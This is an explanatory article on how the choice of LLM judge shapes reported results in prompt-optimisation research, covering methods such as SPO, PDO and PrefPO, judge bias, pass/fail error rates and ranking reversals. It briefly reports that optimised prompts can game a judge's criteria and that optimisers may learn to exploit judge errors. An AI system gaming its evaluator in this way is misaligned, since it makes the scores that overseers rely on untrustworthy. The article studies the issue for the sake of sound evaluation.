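# Using a stronger language model as judge, and how it affects reported prompt-optimisation results

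## Where a judge enters a prompt-optimisation experiment

A prompt is the instruction, often with a few worked examples, that a large language model receives before the question itself. Small changes of wording can greatly affect a model's accuracy. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that one model got 71.8% of grade-school arithmetic problems right with "Let's think step by step", 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together", and 49.4% with a sentence that merged the two. Because such differences are hard to predict from the wording, researchers have built prompt optimisers, algorithms that propose, test and select prompts automatically.

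A prompt optimiser needs a score for every prompt it tries. For arithmetic, a program can compare the model's final number with an answer key. Legal opinions and creative writing have no answer key, so another language model, called a judge, often scores them. Any reported advantage of one optimiser over another then depends partly on that judge.

### One round of optimisation

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*, describe a method, SPO, whose loop is short enough to follow whole. It starts from a simple prompt and three questions from the dataset, without their answers. A language model answers the three questions under that prompt. Each round then runs as follows:

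1. A second model reads the current best prompt together with the answers it produced, notes their drawbacks, and writes a new prompt.
2. The answering model takes the same three questions under the new prompt.
3. A judge reads the old and new answers and picks the set that better meets the task's requirements. Four randomised repeats of this comparison dampen the judge's biases, though Xiang and colleagues grant that some remain.
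4. If the new answers win, the new prompt becomes the current best. Otherwise the loop drops it and tries again from the old one.

A round takes eight model calls, and the prompt kept after ten rounds is the result. Other optimisers propose more candidates at once, keep several between rounds, or replace the judge in step 3 with an answer key, but they follow the same sequence of proposing, running, scoring and keeping.

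### What each optimiser learns from

OPRO, from Yang and colleagues, learns from accuracy on labelled examples. It gives a language model up to twenty earlier prompts, each with its training accuracy, and prompts it to write a new one that will score higher. MIPROv2 also learns from scores, but it searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced its predecessor, MIPRO, which uses scores on small batches of data to fit a statistical model that predicts which combinations will do well.

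ProTeGi, the method in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023), revises a prompt using written criticism. It collects examples that the prompt got wrong, asks a language model what in the prompt could have caused the mistakes, and has it edit the prompt accordingly. The paper calls the criticisms "gradients", after the quantities that show in which direction to adjust a neural network during training. *TextGrad* (2024) extends the analogy to a chain of feedback. *Can Textual Gradient Work in Federated Learning?* (2025) describes the chain as three model calls: the first evaluates a response, the second turns the evaluation into feedback on the response, and the third turns that feedback into changes to the prompt.

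GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) learns from a score and any text produced by the run and its scoring, such as compiler errors, a list of unmet constraints, or the documents that a search failed to find. It keeps prompts that do best on at least one validation example, even when other prompts have a higher average score.

SPO, as above, learns from a judge's choice between two sets of outputs. PDO (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025, *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*) does the same in a kind of tournament. It keeps a win record for every pair of prompts, uses it to decide which two to compare next, and periodically adds variants of the leading prompt. PrefPO (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026, *PrefPO*) asks the judge for a preference and a written explanation, then rewrites the losing prompt. Its judge sees only the outputs, so a prompt's description of itself cannot affect the choice.

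Methods built for labelled data can also run on a judge's scores. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, did this with ProTeGi on LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law-school examinations. Marks between 0 and 1 don't give ProTeGi clear errors to criticise, so they used answers that scored lower than the original prompt's answer to the same question.

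### Four roles, sometimes one model

A language model can do four jobs in these experiments. The task model answers questions under the prompt being tested. The optimiser model writes or revises prompts. The optimisation judge supplies the scores, preferences or comments that guide the search. The evaluation judge gives the final scores that the paper reports.

Papers use other names for these jobs. Yang and colleagues call the task model the "scorer LLM", which is misleading because it produces the answers, which are then scored by comparison with the answer key. Xiang and colleagues call the optimisation judge the "evaluation model", and Singhal and colleagues call it the "discriminator". The "reflection" model in GEPA is an optimiser model.

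The table lists five experiments. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended questions, and Xiang and colleagues used its writing, roleplay and humanities categories. IFEval-Hard consists of 148 instructions whose constraints a program can check. MS MARCO contains real search-engine questions with human-written answers.

| Experiment | Task model | Optimiser model | Optimisation judge | Evaluation judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
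| OPRO on arithmetic, one run (Yang and colleagues) | PaLM 2-L | PaLM 2-L | none | none |
| SPO on MT-Bench (Xiang and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| PrefPO on IFEval-Hard (Singhal and colleagues) | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | none |
| ProTeGi on law exams, one condition (Elganayni and colleagues) | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B |
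| PDO on MS MARCO (Wu and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |

Wu and colleagues name Llama 3.3 70B as the model that writes prompts, judges preferences and does the final evaluation in their main experiments. They also chose reasoning tasks on which that model is sensitive to instructions, so it is the task model too. Elganayni and colleagues deliberately let each task model write its own prompts, so that differences between runs would come from the judge's feedback. A model that both answers and judges may favour its own style, a tendency known as self-preference.

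A "stronger judge" usually means one more capable than the task model, but the table shows why a reader needs to know which model the judge is stronger than and what role it served. GPT-5 is stronger than GPT-4o, but in PrefPO it guides the search and isn't used to calculate the reported pass rate. GPT-4o is a stronger judge for GPT-4o-mini's answers, but much less clearly so for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. In the law-exam experiments, Qwen3-32B also grades the answers of Qwen3-235B, a model from the same family with about seven times as many parameters.

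### Forms of judging

In pointwise judging the judge sees one output at a time and gives it a mark. If $f_p(x)$ is the task model's output on question $x$ under prompt $p$, and $s$ is the judge's mark, the prompt's score over $n$ questions is the average

$$S(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s\big(x_k, f_p(x_k)\big).$$

In pairwise judging, the judge compares the outputs of two prompts, $p$ and $q$, on the same question and picks the better one. The win rate of $p$ is the share of the $n$ questions on which the judge picks $p$'s output.

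Pointwise marks are reliable only if the judge is consistent, so that a 4 means the same thing on the first answer and the five-hundredth. Pairwise judging only requires the judge to choose the better of two outputs, but the choice can depend on which output comes first, so experimenters randomise the order. It can also require many comparisons. Fifty candidate prompts make 1,225 pairs, each of which needs comparisons on many questions, and PDO uses a tournament largely to avoid comparing every pair. Wu and colleagues tried both forms on the same fifty prompts, and pairwise judging selected the better prompt in seven of eight combinations of model and task. They used a judge's marks to decide which prompt was better, so the result supports pairwise judging for guiding a search but doesn't show that people would agree with its choices.

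Either form can include a reference answer, a known good answer that the judge reads alongside the output. PDO uses the same Llama model with and without one. During optimisation, the model compares two MS MARCO answers without a reference answer. During evaluation, it scores each final answer from 1 to 5 against the dataset's own answer.

A judge that is given a reference answer doesn't have to work out the answer itself. Singhal and colleagues ran PrefPO with and without showing its GPT-5 judge the expected answers, on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning problems with fixed answers. On questions about ambiguous pronouns, the final prompts reached 81.8% accuracy with the expected answers and 67.7% without. On formal fallacies, the expected answers made no real difference (91.9% with them, 92.9% without). GPT-5 by itself gets 72.0% of the pronoun questions and 98.0%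 of the fallacies right, so the expected answers helped on the task where the judge was less accurate. But they made no difference on causal judgement, where GPT-5 gets only 70.6% right.

### Which reported results depend on a judge

Tasks whose answers a label or a program can check are verifiable, and their final scores need no judge. They include multiple-choice questions in BBH, arithmetic, the hate-speech and fake-news classification on which Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi, and the programmatic checks in IFEval-Hard, such as whether a response reaches a required length. A judge provides the marks for MS MARCO answers, the win rates on MT-Bench and the scores on open-ended law questions. Elganayni and colleagues left out LEXam's multiple-choice questions because they need no judge. Some benchmarks mix kinds of score. PUPA, one of the six in the GEPA study, combines the quality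 of a response with how much personal information it leaks, so a reader has to find out what grades the quality before deciding how far to trust the total.

A judge can affect a result even when the final score comes from an answer key. When PDO or PrefPO runs on BBH without labels to guide the search, a judge decides which prompts look promising, and an answer key is then used to score the winner. A poor judge in the search makes the method look worse because it picks weaker prompts, but it cannot inflate their accuracy. If a poor judge does the final scoring instead, it can distort the result in either direction.

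One paper often contains both kinds of result, so each claim has to be sorted separately. Xiang and colleagues rank SPO against five other optimisers on labelled tasks only, where it averages 66.9 to OPRO's 66.6. They use GPT-4o as a judge on MT-Bench, to compare models with SPO prompts against models without them. That comparison includes no other optimiser, so GPT-4o's judgements had no influence on SPO's place in the ranking.

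The PrefPO study used an answer key to measure accuracy on BBH, where PrefPO averaged 87.5%, MIPROv2 87.3% and GEPA 87.0%. It used a GPT-4.1 judge to measure how often prompts game the criteria on IFEval-Hard, and the judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. The same judge flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts, so Singhal and colleagues advise relying on the relative difference and treating the absolute rates with caution.

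### Why strong models became the usual judges

Before researchers used language models as judges, they scored free text with formulas. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text, and later measures compare numerical representations of the two texts. Elganayni and colleagues note that word overlap correlates poorly with human ratings, and that a legal answer's representation can be close to the reference's even when its reasoning is wrong. Human graders avoid these faults, but an optimiser that tests dozens of prompts on hundreds of questions would need them at every step.

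Elganayni and colleagues credit *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) with formalising the use of language models as judges. The paper reported that, on general chat questions, model judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. This finding does not automatically extend to law exams and other specialist tasks.

Strong judges are preferred because, when two prompts lead to different answers, the judge has to tell which is right, and a model that could not solve the problem itself would probably struggle to do so. Wu and colleagues therefore expect stronger models to give more reliable preferences, but at a substantially higher price. They suggest using a stronger model during the search and then running the finished prompt on a cheaper one.

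On the law exam, changing the judge moved the score more than optimising the prompt did. Answering with the benchmark's original prompt, Qwen3-32B scores 60.99 out of 100 when it judges its own answers, 55.78 when DeepSeek-V3 judges them, and 45.15 when an ensemble keeps the lowest mark from three judges. Optimising the prompt added 4.20 points with Qwen3-32B as judge and 2.79 with DeepSeek-V3.

A judge's bias can change which optimiser wins a comparison if it affects one method's outputs more than the other's. Suppose methods A and B produce prompts whose outputs a judge $J$ marks, and let $\Delta_J = S_J(A) - S_J(B)$ be the gap between their average marks. Taking five points off every answer leaves $\Delta_J$ unchanged, but taking five points off only the kind of answer A tends to produce can turn a win for A into a loss. The sign of $\Delta_J$ determines the reported winner, so what matters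 is whether that sign stays the same under another judge.

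## How a judge's errors change the gap between two methods

Suppose some standard, such as an answer key or a panel of experts, fixes the average mark $T(A)$ that method A's outputs deserve. The judge's bias on those outputs, $b_J(A) = S_J(A) - T(A)$, is the average amount by which judge $J$ marks them too high. It is negative if the marks are too low. Subtracting B's average mark from A's gives

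$$\Delta_J = \big[T(A) - T(B)\big] + \big[b_J(A) - b_J(B)\big].$$

The reported gap is the true gap plus the difference between the judge's two biases, so a shared bias cancels, however large it is.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The answer key then showed how far off the judge was. These are the results with Mistral Large as judge:

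| Subject | Model | True accuracy | Judged accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Gemma 3 | 33.4% | 72.3% | +38.9 |
| Law | Qwen 2.5 | 30.8% | 69.8% | +39.0 |
| Biology | Gemma 3 | 76.6% | 69.9% | −6.7 |
| Biology | Qwen 2.5 | 71.8% | 82.6% | +10.8 |

On law, the judge reported more than double each model's true accuracy, but the gap it reported between them was 2.5 points, close to the true gap of 2.6. On biology, its errors were much smaller, but it underrated Gemma 3 and overrated Qwen 2.5, so Gemma 3's true lead of 4.8 points became a deficit of 12.7. Some of these errors may reflect different standards, because the judge had to assess the reasoning, while the answer key records only the final option. Fiedler attributes the nearly correct gap on law to luck. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, was much better at telling good law answers from bad ones, but it put Qwen 2.5 ahead by 4.0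 points, with a margin of error that included a tie.

The same thing can happen when only the prompt changes. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented cities, films and scientists, and counted unsupported claims after different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer, which used rules and sent ambiguous responses to a judge, found 9.3 points more unsupported claims when the follow-up expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than when it neutrally asked the model to reconsider. On the same cases, a separate rater found a difference of 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. That rater was also a language model, so the true gap remains uncertain, but a second rater from another model family also found 2.3 points.

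### Pass/fail judging

Many judges only pass or fail an answer. Two rates describe their errors: sensitivity, the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and specificity, the share of bad answers that it rejects. If a method's true pass rate is $p$, the judge will report

$$\text{observed rate} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times (1-\text{specificity}).$$

The first term counts good answers that pass, and the second counts bad answers that pass by mistake.

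Suppose method A has a true pass rate of 0.70, method B has 0.66, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 on both. A's observed rate is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.725, and B's is 0.66 × 0.95 + 0.34 × 0.20 = 0.695. A still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.04 to 0.03 because B has more bad answers for the judge to pass by mistake, so the judge overstates B's rate by 0.035 and A's by only 0.025.

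*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges the formula as (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × $p$ + (1 − specificity). If the error rates are the same for both methods, the last term cancels, and the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.75. The methods therefore keep their order as long as the judge does better than guessing. The formula can also be solved for $p$ to correct a score when the error rates are known.

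Now suppose the judge's specificity on B's outputs is only 0.70, perhaps because B's prompt makes wrong answers sound more authoritative. B's observed rate becomes 0.66 × 0.95 + 0.34 × 0.30 = 0.729, which is higher than A's. Over 1,000 questions, the judge passes 34 more of B's bad answers than before, which more than erases A's observed lead of 30. Even a specificity of 0.71 would have put B ahead. Such a difference may not be accidental, because an optimiser that learns from a judge can come to exploit the judge's errors.

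Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives the general formula for comparing two versions of a product. Writing Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity on each method's outputs, it becomes

$$\Delta_J = (\mathrm{Se}_B + \mathrm{Sp}_B - 1)(p_A - p_B) + (\mathrm{Se}_A - \mathrm{Se}_B)\,p_A - (\mathrm{Sp}_A - \mathrm{Sp}_B)(1 - p_A).$$

In the example this is 0.65 × 0.04 − 0.10 × 0.30 = −0.004. The share of good answers multiplies the difference in sensitivity, so a small difference distorts the measured gap most when most answers are good. In Schultzberg's own example, a new version raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% on the old version's outputs and 87% on the new one's, with a specificity of 95% on both, so the measured pass rate falls by 0.25 percentage points. Fiedler's biology reversal has the same cause, but the difference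 in sensitivity is larger. Mistral Large accepted an estimated 98.8% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's.

### Why high average accuracy does not protect a ranking

In the reversed example, the judge is right about 90.5% of A's answers and 86.5% of B's. Its overall accuracy of 88.5% would look respectable in a paper, but its scores still rank the worse method higher.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out how accurate a judge must be to guarantee that it ranks two methods correctly. If a judge agrees with the truth on a share $r$ of a method's outputs, it can overstate or understate that method's score by up to $1-r$. In the worst case, all its errors on the better method's outputs reject good answers and all its errors on the other's accept bad ones, so the correct order is guaranteed only when the true gap exceeds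 $2(1-r)$. With 90% agreement, the gap must exceed 20 points. A 4-point gap requires agreement above 98%. Had a judge measured SPO's 0.3-point lead over OPRO, the guarantee would have required agreement above 99.85%.

Few judges will err in exactly opposite directions on two methods, so this bound is pessimistic for an ordinary comparison. But Dorner and colleagues also found that when Llama 3 70B supplied the labels for MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which it scores 79%, the ranking of ten leading models was very different from the true order. This is partly because a judge that relies on its own answers will mark a model's correct answer wrong whenever the judge's own answer is wrong. They prove that, for questions with two options, if every model is right wherever the judge is right, and on some further questions too, the judge ranks the models in exactly the reverse order. *Correlated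 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related pattern in real benchmark results, where judges understated the accuracy of models more accurate than themselves. A judge could similarly understate the benefit of a prompt that helps the task model with the hardest questions.

Pooled accuracy can also hide differences between prompts. Crayton's scorer agreed with the reference rater on 92.4% of 288 responses, but it wrongly flagged 7 of 21 acceptable responses under one prompt and 1 of 38 under another. These groups are small, so the variation across the six prompts could be due to chance. Crayton estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference in this error rate would take about 292 acceptable responses per prompt.

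### Lenient judges and gaps near the top of the scale

A lenient judge errs more by accepting bad answers than by rejecting good ones. With pass/fail judging, this means low specificity, which shrinks the measured gap. If the judge in the example had a specificity of 0.40 on both methods, A's 4-point lead would shrink to 1.4 points. The number of questions needed to detect a gap grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so the experiment would need about eight times as many questions as with a perfect judge.

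The top mark on a numeric scale limits how much a judge can overrate an answer. Suppose a judge adds half a point to every answer on a 1–5 scale but cannot go above 5. Answers that deserve 3.0 and 3.3 receive 3.5 and 3.8, so the gap stays at 0.3. Answers that deserve 4.5 and 4.8 both receive 5. In the gap equation, the better answer gets a bonus of 0.2 and the worse one 0.5, which cancels the true difference of 0.3.

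In practice, marks do cluster at the top of the scale. In *ConVAWG* (2026), a study of synthetic dialogues, four judges gave 171,155 ratings on a 1–5 scale, of which 57.5% were exactly 5 and 89.3% were 4 or higher. How closely marks cluster depends on the judge. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had models mark solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two Qwen3 judges put most solutions near 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much of the scale. Since optimisers aim to produce good answers, comparisons between their final prompts often fall in this crowded range.

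A judge that compresses the range of marks causes a different problem from one that is uniformly harsh or generous. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared twelve judges with human graders on essays from Brazil's national school-leaving examination, which are marked from 0 to 1,000. The most generous judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 below. If an offset like that were the same for every essay, it would cancel in a comparison between two methods. But on average the judges also marked the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low, and adding the same number of points to every mark can't correct that. Chance in the human marks may explain part of this pattern, since the essays with the highest marks will include some that the graders overrated.

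### Random and directional error

A judge may pass an answer on one run and fail it on the next, or mark some answers too high and others too low regardless of which method produced them. Such random errors average out over many questions, though with pass/fail judging they still shrink the gap, as described above. More data makes the smaller gap easier to detect, but it does not remove a directional error, which favours one method's outputs.

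In the reversed example, the judge's scores put B ahead by 0.4 points. With 1,000 independent questions per method, the standard error of the gap is about 2 points, and a careful researcher would report a tie. With a million questions, the standard error falls to about 0.06 points, and the researcher would confidently report that the worse method was better. As Schultzberg notes, more tasks make a biased result more precise without making it less biased. Repeating the judge's calls has the same limit, since a bias toward one prompt's style would remain in all four of SPO's repeats.

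*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured how often more verdicts help. Han and Kim took 4,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous models' answers, and had five judges compare the same answers. In 23 pairs of models, people preferred one model at least 60% of the time. For each of these pairs, they drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts, where enough were available, and checked whether the samples favoured the model that people preferred.

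Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reliably matched the human preference on 22 of the 23 pairs with only 25 verdicts, while human votes needed at least 50 on eight pairs. Where these two judges shared people's preferences, their verdicts were less noisy than individual votes. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna failed to reliably match the human preference on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, at any sample size tested. Some of those pairs may have been near-ties for the judge, which a larger sample could settle. But among pairs with a statistically significant human preference, GPT-6 Luna also had a significant preference on 14, and on seven of those it favoured the other model. More verdicts would only strengthen those seven results, so a larger sample cannot resolve the disagreement. The disagreement doesn't prove that Luna was wrong about quality, because the votes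 record what people liked.

### Good overall agreement, poor choices on one question

Researchers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a whole dataset. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tests whether a judge that does reasonably well on this check can also pick the best of several answers to one question. Landesberg used 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models of two sizes, some produced under a different system prompt. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores supplied with the data.

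GPT-5's marks had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Choosing the answer GPT-5 marked highest found the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for picking at random. This method achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

Most of the overall agreement came from differences between questions. Some questions got poor answers from every model, which lowered both GPT-5's marks and the reference scores. Differences between questions made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's marks and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, but they don't help choose between answers to the same question. GPT-5 also used only about 20 distinct marks, and it gave both answers the same mark in 67% of pairs. Adding deliberately unhelpful answers to the test raised the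 overall correlation to 0.82, but GPT-5 was no better at separating similar answers.

Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly recovered much of the lost information. On 7,000 matched pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which inflate both shares. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed computing budget, pairwise judging did worse than marking each answer separately.

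GPT-5 may still rank two prompt optimisers correctly despite these results. Landesberg considers overall agreement often suitable for comparing whole systems because, if the errors are random, a weak signal on each question can add up to a clear one over thousands. But when two methods answer the same questions, differences in difficulty cancel out of $\Delta_J$, so the comparison depends only on how well the judge separates answers to the same question. A high correlation across a mixed dataset is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell two good prompts apart. The problem is worse during the search, where an optimiser may average over very few questions (SPO uses three).

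## What a stronger judge improves and which biases remain

A stronger judge is usually better at telling two answers to the same question apart, but how much better depends on the question. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and measured their agreement with reference verdicts by kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the hard items of JudgeBench, kappa ranged from 0.271 to 0.875, while on MT-Bench's chat questions it ranged only from 0.376 to 0.511 for the same judges. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, argue that stronger judges become necessary as models' answers grow more sophisticated, and that most earlier benchmarks tested only whether a judge shared people's preferences. A stronger judge therefore helps more in comparing prompts for advanced mathematics than in comparing prompts for casual chat.

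*Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) isolated the effect of judge size by using one family of models, Qwen2.5, with one prompt. Agreement with human votes rose from 36% for the smallest model, at 0.5 billion parameters, to 45% at 7 billion and 50% at 72 billion. The votes included ties, so 50% is better than guessing. Judges below 7 billion parameters did no better than a rule that always picks the longer answer. When the judges ranked 26 models, the gains levelled off sooner, and the 32-billion and 72-billion judges matched the human ranking about equally well.

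A more capable judge also doesn't necessarily agree more closely with people. In Han and Kim's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched human preferences on more pairs of models than the newer Claude Opus 5.5 did.

### Similar accuracy, different errors

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared ten recent reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and the open-weight gpt-oss 120b. In one task, the judges decided whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had correctly answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects. For each question, they were given Gemini's answer and the verified correct answer. Combining the ten models with three levels of detail in the judge's prompt and two levels of reasoning effort gave 60 designs.

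The designs were 96.5% accurate on average, and the worst reached 92.7%. The reference answers probably helped a great deal, and the way the correct verdicts were decided also favours the judges. For 553 of the 600 questions, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the verdict of at least 90% of the designs as correct, so a mistake that nearly all the judges shared would count as a correct answer. They resolved the other 47 questions by hand, and mean accuracy on those was 64.4%.

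The most accurate judge was gpt-oss 120b, at 97.9%, ahead of GPT-5.5 (97.0%), Claude Sonnet 5 (96.3%) and GPT-5.6 Terra (95.6%). Lowering the reasoning effort made almost no difference. A cheap judge may therefore be good enough when a reference answer is available.

The judges differed much more in the kind of mistake they made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer. It was 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a difference of 56.1 percentage points. Across all ten models, it fell by 28.9 points when a long prompt with rules and worked examples replaced a bare instruction. Because leniency is a share of errors, and errors were rare, these large shifts involve few answers. Multiplying the published shares by the error counts gives the following:

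| Judge | Verdicts | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Effect on the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3,600 | 208 | 6 | +5.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3,600 | 65 | 93 | −0.8 points |
| All ten models, bare instruction | 12,000 | 330 | 76 | +2.1 points |
| All ten models, long prompt | 12,000 | 249 | 226 | +0.2 points |

Switching the judge model changes the reported pass rate by 6.4 points, and switching prompts changes it by 1.9. The first shift is larger than many reported gaps between prompt optimisers, so pass rates from papers with different judges aren't comparable. Within one paper, a shift that affects both methods equally cancels out when they are compared. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been generous partly because the answers came from another Gemini model. If so, its errors would not affect every method equally.

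The long prompt did not improve accuracy, because it prevented 81 wrong acceptances but added 150 wrong rejections. A detailed rubric can still be worthwhile if accepting a bad answer is worse than rejecting a good one.

Leniency measured this way also depends on the share of answers that are good. If 80% of the answers are good, a judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity wrongly rejects 4% of all answers and wrongly accepts 1%, so its leniency is 20%. If only 20% are good, the same judge's leniency is 80%. Sensitivity and specificity on each method's outputs are more informative for comparing prompts.

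### The rating scale

In a second task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the same ten models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity. Combining the ten models with three levels of prompt detail and four numerical scales gave 120 designs. After the ratings were converted to a scale of 1 to 7, a design's average rating differed from the average human rating by a mean of only 0.11 points.

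Changing only the rating scale could move the average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points. Most of this shift came from the −3 to 3 scale, where 0 looks like "neutral" but on this task should mean halfway between harmless and hateful. The average toxicity error was 0.31 points on that scale and between 0.10 and 0.13 on the others. The 0–1 and 0–100 scales also gave somewhat smaller errors on individual sentences than the two coarser scales.

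No model was best throughout. GLM-5.3 agreed most closely with people in four of the twelve combinations of toxicity prompt and scale, but came ninth in two others. How judges rank under one prompt and scale may therefore be a poor guide to how they would rank under another.

Pairwise judging does not require choosing a numerical scale. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that absolute scores are likely to change more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. But pairwise judging introduces position bias, discussed below.

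### Choosing a method from a small sample

During a search, the judge often has to choose between methods after seeing their outputs on a few examples. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a similar choice in database software in *Access Paths for Efficient Ordering with Large Language Models*. They sorted search results by relevance, using a language model to score or compare the passages. Several sorting algorithms can organise those model calls, and the best one varies by query.

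Zhao and colleagues' system runs the sorting algorithms that fit the budget on a sample of 20 items. A judge picks the best of the resulting orderings, and the algorithm that produced it then sorts the full list. They kept Llama 3.1 70B as the sorting model and tried three judges on 54 queries: Llama itself, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored the final lists with nDCG@10, which reaches 1 when the top ten results are in the ideal order.

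The stronger judges did not consistently choose better algorithms. Llama's best score at any spending limit was 0.695, while Haiku scored 0.689 and Sonnet 0.671 at the highest limit. The Claude models did slightly better when measured by how often their choice matched or beat the best single algorithm. At the highest limit, Haiku's choice did so on 18 of the 54 queries, Sonnet's on 14 and Llama's on 12. At lower limits, neither Claude model did worse than Llama on this measure.

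With so few queries, differences of this size could easily be chance. Zhao and colleagues also set reasoning effort to minimal, which may have held the Claude models back. And if 20 items don't reveal which algorithm will do best on the full list, no judge can make up for the missing information. The same limit applies to a prompt optimiser that tests each prompt on a handful of questions, whichever judge it uses. (Wu and colleagues, for instance, tried Claude 4.5 as PDO's preference judge.)

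### How many human labels a judge can save

Human labels can correct a judge's bias. Suppose people check $n$ of a method's outputs, chosen at random, and the judge marks those and $N$ others. If $s$ is the human score and $\tilde{s}$ the judge's, the corrected average is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j-\tilde{s}_j\right).$$

The first term is the judge's average on the outputs that people did not check. The second estimates how far off the judge is, using the outputs that people did check. The result is right on average however biased the judge is, but it is noisy if $n$ is small.

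Dorner and colleagues worked out how many labels this approach can save, which depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's scores and the true ones. Even with unlimited judgements and the best possible weighting of judgements and labels, reaching a given precision takes at least a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the labels needed without a judge. They also prove that if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can save at most half the labels.

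An example shows why high agreement doesn't help more. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and 90% of a judge's verdicts are correct. The judge makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers. A judge that passed every answer would also be 90% correct, but its verdicts would carry no information. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones, so half its rejections are mistaken. In that case $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and the judge saves 44% of the labels.

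The proof assumes that both scores are either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the correction is unbiased and doesn't use the content of a question to predict the judge's errors. It also treats the model's score and the judge's agreement as comparable measures of ability, which makes sense only when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the savings stayed below half except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge give its confidence as a probability helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, the savings slightly exceeded half for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate.

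The limit does not apply to a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model it judges. If the judge makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes, where $\varepsilon$ is below 1, a set of labels can replace one up to $2/\varepsilon$ times as large. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could therefore save up to three quarters of the labels. Such an advantage is plausible when a frontier model judges a small, cheap task model, or when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Reference answers can make checking that easy. They also take human effort, but one reference answer can be used for every prompt tested on that question, while a label covers only a single output.

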